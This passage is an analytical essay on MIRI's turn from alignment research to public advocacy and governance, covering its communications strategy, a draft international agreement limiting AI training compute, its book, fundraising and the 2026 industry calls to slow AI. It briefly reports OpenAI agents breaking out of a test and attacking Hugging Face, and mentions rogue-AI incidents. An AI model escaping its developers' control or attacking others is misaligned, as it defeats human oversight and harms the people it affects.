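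Suitable researchers are hard to find, which weakens the argument MIRI might make that they can start once a halt begins. MIRI had spent years looking for this unusual kind of mathematician. People who leave the field for other jobs may not come back, and much of what they know is not written down.

A critic in the thread argued for maximizing the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of alignment insights. If advocacy doubles the delay but the rate halves, alignment is no further along at the end. The critic thought it made sense to concentrate solely on a pause if the pause would be almost complete and last indefinitely.

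MIRI wants that kind of halt, one that would last until people's understanding had changed drastically. Slower research would therefore mean a longer halt, but not necessarily a worse outcome. However, a longer halt has more time to collapse. If, to use invented numbers, a halt had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting twenty years and a 40% chance of lasting eighteen. Research that shortened the necessary work by two years would then raise the chance of the halt lasting long enough by about four percentage points. That gain depends on a halt happening at all, which MIRI thought very unlikely.

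### Leaving alignment to enhanced humans

The missing reason could be Soares and Yudkowsky's view that people should become smarter before they attempt alignment. If they are right, a halt would not make the team's research succeed, because the researchers would not be smart enough to do it.

In the January update, MIRI added Soares's further reason for this route, which was that regulators would find it hard to tell when it had become safe to resume work on AI. He argued that enhancing humans, or emulating a whole human brain on a computer, carries far lower risks and has much clearer measures of success. Officials can more easily check whether a treatment has made people better at solving problems than whether a superintelligence shares human goals. Soares thought this route could also bring many of the near-term benefits of an aligned AGI.

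The commenter who had compared alignment researchers to physicists looking for the ether doubted the premise, and thought that unenhanced people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. Another commenter, on the newsletter, worried that genetically enhanced children would pose their own alignment problem, because intelligent people often look down on less intelligent ones, and children who face envy or discrimination over their genes could come to dislike humanity. This commenter hoped that researchers were also looking for genes for altruism and resilience.

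This worry is fair, though enhanced people would still share most of their biology and upbringing with everyone else, which no AI does. If a few of them turned out badly, they would also be less dangerous than a single misaligned superintelligence, unless they built one.

The reader who objected to the closure had anticipated Soares and Yudkowsky's point, arguing that if smarter people are going to solve alignment, today's researchers can still leave them as much useful work as possible. Soares's own comparison with Faraday supports this, since Maxwell started from Faraday's notes. But much smarter people might quickly redo a few researchers' work, or find that it started from the wrong concepts. The work would therefore have some value to them, though probably a modest amount, and that would depend on the researchers writing up their results clearly, as Demski now intended to do.

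MIRI did not mention enhancement when it announced the closure, and not everyone there shared the two men's view. But that view was on record five months earlier, and it explains the decision better than the reason MIRI gave, because it applies with or without a halt. If present-day researchers can't solve alignment, the value of a halt depends on the plan for producing better researchers, and MIRI's accounts give no sign that it was spending money on that.

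## The communications and technical governance teams and their results

MIRI spent its money on two new teams rather than on human enhancement. The communications team warns policymakers and the public that smarter-than-human AI could kill everyone, and the Technical Governance Team works out how governments could stop anyone from building it.

### From a plain message to a worldwide halt

In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI (2024) set out to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, everywhere in the world. Gretta Duleba, who wrote the strategy and managed the communications team, expected persuasion to work roughly like this:

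1. MIRI explains the danger plainly to policymakers, their advisers and the public.
2. Advisers who think clearly about risk, especially those with experience in national security, help policymakers judge MIRI's claims. Worried voters make politicians more willing to act.
3. Policymakers come to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their own children.
4. They pass laws strong enough to prevent this, and enforce them.
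5. The major powers halt frontier AI development worldwide.

Duleba also wanted to reach technical readers, partly because they could hold MIRI's arguments to a high standard. She didn't expect to convince most recognized AI experts and thought MIRI could succeed without them.

As a smaller request in the meantime, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to prepare the off-switch it had proposed in January. The name caused some confusion. In late November 2025, Bourgon told a Canadian House of Commons committee that "branding is hard" and that building an off-switch did not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He added that the political will for an enforceable agreement did not exist yet.

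The step from understanding to legislation is the most doubtful. Duleba wrote that policymakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood the danger. But some people who say they understand it keep building AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by members of MIRI's governance team, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It attributes continued development to a collective action problem, in which everybody would be safer if all developers stopped but no developer gains much by stopping alone. Governments that distrust each other can face the same problem.

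Governments might also agree to a halt without accepting MIRI's view. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would reduce the risk of mass unemployment, war and misuse of AI, so people who don't worry about misalignment could support one. That helps MIRI's goal but weakens the argument that only MIRI's full message can achieve it.

### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic, to stay within the Overton window (the range of proposals that people currently take seriously), and to avoid damaging MIRI's credibility by sounding strange. MIRI declined for three reasons. Many organizations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and Duleba said that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but took milder positions in public. She also thought that audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when someone was manipulating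 them. Above all, she believed that mild language would never persuade anyone to adopt the drastic measures MIRI wanted.

The first reason is the strongest because it would hold even if bluntness persuaded fewer people on average. Many organizations were already moderate, so another would add little, but a blunt one might reach people the others had missed. The third reason depends on believing that smaller measures are nearly worthless. Someone who thinks inspections or safety standards would substantially reduce the risk has more to lose from being ignored. Duleba accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, which is a serious drawback if little time is left.

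Paul Christiano argued for intermediate steps in a lecture series in late 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the world should probably slow down now, until it had the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. His proposals included transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, and he explained why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

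Christiano shows that someone can be very alarmed, say so openly and still ask for less than an immediate halt. MIRI does something similar when it asks for an off-switch. MIRI's candor about the danger is therefore easier to defend than a rule against moderate demands, and it has not strictly followed such a rule.

MIRI chose to leave protests and grassroots campaigns to others because they did not suit its strengths, though some of its staff joined protests on their own. PauseAI, a campaign group, took on much of this work. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, its conference included lobbying training, meetings and a protest, and its demands included a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI.

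MIRI did not focus on demonstrating frightening AI capabilities. Duleba thought nobody could really demonstrate the capabilities that worried MIRI most until it was too late, though she supported others who wanted to show earlier signs of them. MIRI also wanted to find another spokesperson so it could rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck.

### A slow first year

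At the start of 2024, the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger. By the end of April, it had hired Harlan Stewart, Joe Rogero and Mitchell Howe. Howe reported in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that some team members were disappointed by how little they published that year.

One reason was a disagreement about whom they were writing for. MIRI's senior staff knew the many ways in which clever people misunderstand its arguments, while the new writers had experience explaining hard ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba considered the disagreement a major obstacle to finishing anything. She interviewed people with different levels of knowledge about AI, and Rogero tried services that test messages quickly, but many questions were still open at the end of the year.

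MIRI's standards made the writing harder too. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Howe explained that readers might mistake an engaging style for salesmanship and look for hidden motives. He preferred to say that MIRI was barely trying to persuade anyone and was presenting facts as it understood them. Among these he listed both that water flows downhill and that powerful AIs built with existing methods will pursue goals incompatible with human survival. Experts dispute the claim about AI, so readers who know this may trust MIRI less when it presents the two as equally certain.

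Howe also noted that media demand for MIRI's spokespeople had fallen somewhat since 2023. MIRI had changed its strategy partly because of the attention it received that year.

The team still finished what Duleba had planned. She had wanted to start with durable "rock" content before putting more effort into "wave" content that responds to the news. Her list included a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference. MIRI missed its 2024 launch dates for the website but opened it in early 2025, then released the book and an online supplement that September.

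### The Technical Governance Team

The Technical Governance Team, which MIRI began building in early 2024, does research to support rules on AI, including work on how inspectors could tell whether a data center is training a forbidden system. According to MIRI (2025), the team regularly answers governments' requests for comments and information. In 2024 and 2025, it took part in the working groups for the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, where it tried to make the rules cover the risk of misaligned AI.

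In May 2025, the team published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, they regulate it as lightly as they do today. In another, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage. The team favored a third, in which governments build an off-switch and later use it for a coordinated halt, and judged the danger of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three.

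The team's later work includes a fellowship for outside researchers and short memos for policymakers. According to the list of updates on MIRI's website, one memo collects statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures about their willingness to coordinate on AI. Another explains a mathematical discovery by an internal OpenAI model.

### What the draft agreement would limit

The team's most ambitious proposal is a draft international agreement, published in November 2025. It grew out of a draft treaty that the team wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares and others. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that restricts the two main causes of AI progress, computing power and better algorithms.

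The limits on computing power depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses in total. Researchers call these operations FLOP.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below the amount of computation used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Under the agreement, people could keep using such models, but nobody could train another one at that scale.

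Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s (Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, an assumed but realistic rate, sixteen of them would take about four years to reach the upper limit and about two weeks to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make it hard to break the ban in secret, but someone could still use a small unmonitored cluster for some training that requires approval.

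These limits would become less effective over time unless research were also restricted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about a year and a half, developers could stay within the upper limit and still match a model that takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train today. After ten years, a training run at the limit could match one that uses about 59,000 times as many operations today, and people would eventually be able to develop dangerous AI on home computers. A single advance can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brought roughly two years' worth of these savings at once.

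The coalition would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect. It would still allow work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

### Inspections and violations

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but the two countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

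Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. They could trace sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual power consumption, carry out inspections and reward whistleblowers. Inspectors would then stay at the data centers to see whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips will eventually do some of this work.

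Forbidden research is harder to detect than a data center. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could interview them and listen to whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only known methods, because a new method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

If a country openly broke the agreement or refused to join, the coalition would first deny it advanced chips and the equipment to make them, then turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. This wording is much milder than that of Yudkowsky's 2023 article, which named airstrikes, but it doesn't rule them out.

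The restrictions would remain until it was safe enough to lift them, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment research has a record of success over many years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence.

### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of extinction, which many experts consider plausible, rather than on near-certain doom. This largely answers the earlier objection that campaigning on near-certain doom could discredit the case for a pause. They also list the agreement's downsides, including useful AI systems that nobody would build and the loss of the American lead in the technology.

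A more serious difficulty is that a country could keep its chips in monitored facilities for years, then expel the inspectors and start training. If governments destroyed the chips and closed the factories, a violator might need a decade to rebuild them, and others would have time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, a reasonable compromise meant to let people go on using existing AI and make governments more likely to agree.

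Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The authors reply that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This reply should persuade readers who expect alignment to succeed. Readers who share MIRI's pessimism think the present course is more likely to end in extinction than dictatorship, so for them the relevant comparison is between the risk of oppression and the risk of everyone dying.

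The draft may also already be outdated. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it immediately. They warned that once a system existed that could do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, governments would have to control its use as well as limit training. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with hacking abilities comparable to a nation-state's. Mythos may not be capable of the catastrophic harm that Scher and colleagues had in mind, but a new draft would probably need stricter rules on running powerful models.

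### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone will die. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction bestseller list. Its supporters included former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon and a retired three-star general.

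In its fundraising post that December, MIRI gave no sales figure for the book but wrote that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it brought in. MIRI had not expected to make money from it. The book's bestseller ranking is also a poor guide to how many people read it or changed their minds, because bestseller lists rank books against each other over a short period.

Reviews of the book were polarized. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it offers hardly any empirical evidence for its central claims. All three work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, and Matthew Barnett had argued in 2023 that language models should make MIRI more hopeful. A defender replied in a later discussion that an argument about the future can be logically sound without experiments, and that skeptics dismiss the experiments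 as artificial anyway.

The defender is right about the logic, but an argument is only as convincing as its premises. Whether training will produce goals that kill everyone is partly an empirical question, and near-certainty about it needs strong evidence. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the answer, but that doesn't make the objection wrong.

### Donors and staff

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, partly to find out whether donors would fund the new strategy. The communications team had grown to about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expected a budget of around $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research (mostly governance) and the rest for operations.

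MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. About 195 of the donors were new, and they contributed 38% of the individual donations. Returning donors gave the rest.

An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled. Moskovitz gave about three fifths of the money from the fundraiser and these two donations, so MIRI depended heavily on one large donor, as it had when Open Philanthropy funded its research.

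A skeptical commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked why a donor who cares about effectiveness should choose MIRI over similar organizations. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that the new projects couldn't be judged by the old ones. This is fair, since MIRI's failed search for a new kind of AI is weak evidence of whether a publicity campaign is effective, but it also means the new projects need separate evidence that they work.

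### Evidence of influence

MIRI's best evidence of results concerns policymakers. MIRI (2025) reported in its newsletter that it was spending more and more time with them in Washington. Some members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, and Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress in January 2026. Aaron Scher spoke about verification to scientific advisers of the UN Secretary-General. People in government and at think tanks also told MIRI they found the governance team's papers useful.

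These contacts show that officials will listen, which MIRI had doubted before 2023. They are weaker evidence that MIRI influences what officials do, because people tend to be polite to authors about their books, and MIRI wrote that it was unclear how far its conversations would lead to action.

MIRI has few measurements of its effect on the public. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares have received millions of views. In its update *Announcing* (2026), MIRI also cited a survey of the audience's views on extinction risk before and after Soares's talk at Harvard, and wrote that the talk had "made waves". But people who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical of the public, and a survey taken right after the talk can't show whether the effect lasts.

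National polls cover more people but don't isolate MIRI's contribution. An opinion column in Townhall, *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), cites two polls without naming them. In one, from September, a majority favored an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and in the other, 63% believed the technology could destroy humanity. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours observed that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia want more careful AI development but don't yet treat it as one of their most important issues. Politicians can safely ignore a view that doesn't affect how anyone votes, so MIRI would need to make people care more about AI as well as agree with it.

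In November 2026, MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, planning to show a film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, imitates a list of terms and conditions that AI companies have imposed on the public. One of the terms is that AI systems are already escaping their developers' control. On LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would threaten anyone. Another reader replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and are familiar with the idea that AI could kill everyone.

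MIRI could find out who is right by advertising in some cities and not in others, then surveying people in both groups of cities a month later. In 2025 it said it wanted to hire someone to measure which messages work. This seems overdue, since MIRI spends millions of dollars a year on outreach.

Bluntness also affects what the press reports. In October 2026, Soares told the chief executive of The Atlantic that he thought there was a greater than 50% chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years. He called for an end to the training of general-purpose systems and for more work on narrow ones, such as AI for cancer research, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Gioino (2026) covered the interview in Fortune under the headline *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Many people will have read about the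 danger because of this memorable headline, but it leaves out what Soares wants governments to do.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In September 2026, many people inside the AI industry began asking for a slowdown. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* traces the alarm to the disclosure in July that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", as Townhall reported, and the heads of several rival companies expressed support.

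MIRI's book had been out for a year by then and had probably made it easier for others to speak openly about extinction. But none of this shows that MIRI caused the calls. In its autumn newsletter, MIRI itself linked the new global conversation to Coxon's resignation, the appeals from industry and the incidents with rogue AI. Some of the influence clearly ran from the insiders to MIRI, since the news outlet Zeteo published an essay by Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, after the insiders spoke out.

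There is one link to MIRI, but it predates the advocacy. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at MIRI, supported Coxon's warning and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. But he already had his own research agenda when he joined MIRI, so his views can't be credited entirely to MIRI either.

The events are also evidence against MIRI's decision to leave demonstrations to others. The July attack was much less severe than what a superintelligence could do, yet it seems to have alarmed more people in the industry than years of argument had. Nobody planned the attack as a demonstration, but researchers can run safer demonstrations on purpose.

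Most of the industry's calls were for less than MIRI wanted. Amodei asked for slower progress, not a worldwide halt. Some people went further. In November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Team Human, a campaign by more than sixty popular video makers and other creators, demanded an international agreement to slow AI down. MIRI had planned to spend 2026 helping others reach their own audiences, so this is the kind of campaign it hoped for, but the announcement doesn't credit MIRI.

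President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, he said he would do nothing to "stifle" AI and called claims about its risks a "hoax". On September 29, he published an accord in which six companies agreed to monitor their models, set up teams to oversee this, pay for outside assessments and report the results to a committee of their boards. The commitments are voluntary, and none requires a company to slow down. The accord states that it may make sense to turn them into law over time.

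The president's position is a setback for the chain of persuasion in Duleba's strategy, because a US–China agreement needs either his support or that of a successor who disagrees with him. Persuasion could still work, since public opinion and presidents both change. But by late 2026, MIRI had been much more successful at getting attention than at getting legislation passed.

### Whether the work fits the belief

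In December 2024, MIRI wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research internationally. MIRI had not scaled back its goal by 2026, when its leaders endorsed a statement in which Scher said the danger had only recently become known in the policy world.

The draft agreement fits this belief best. Anyone who demands a worldwide halt should be able to explain how it would work, and few other organizations had an incentive to work that out. The off-switch also fits, because it would prepare for a halt that governments don't yet want.

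The work on European rules is harder to justify in these terms, because a code of practice that makes companies report dangers doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. It could help if it gave officials access to the information and skills they would need for a halt, but it could do harm if they came to think that the problem was under control. In 2024 MIRI worried that ordinary politics would turn strong proposals into ineffective compromises, and its governance team now proposes to reach the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The two positions are compatible if each stage makes the next one easier. A registry of AI chips would do that, because inspectors can't monitor chips they haven't found, but a promise by companies to police themselves might not.

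The largest gap in MIRI's work is that it deals mostly with the US federal government, although it believes a halt has to include China. Its memo on Chinese statements is useful for answering Americans who say China would never agree, but it does little to persuade anyone in Beijing. MIRI could reasonably reply that a small Californian nonprofit has almost no influence there, and that an American offer would do more than anything it could write. In that case, MIRI has to persuade Washington first, and Washington then has to persuade China. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.
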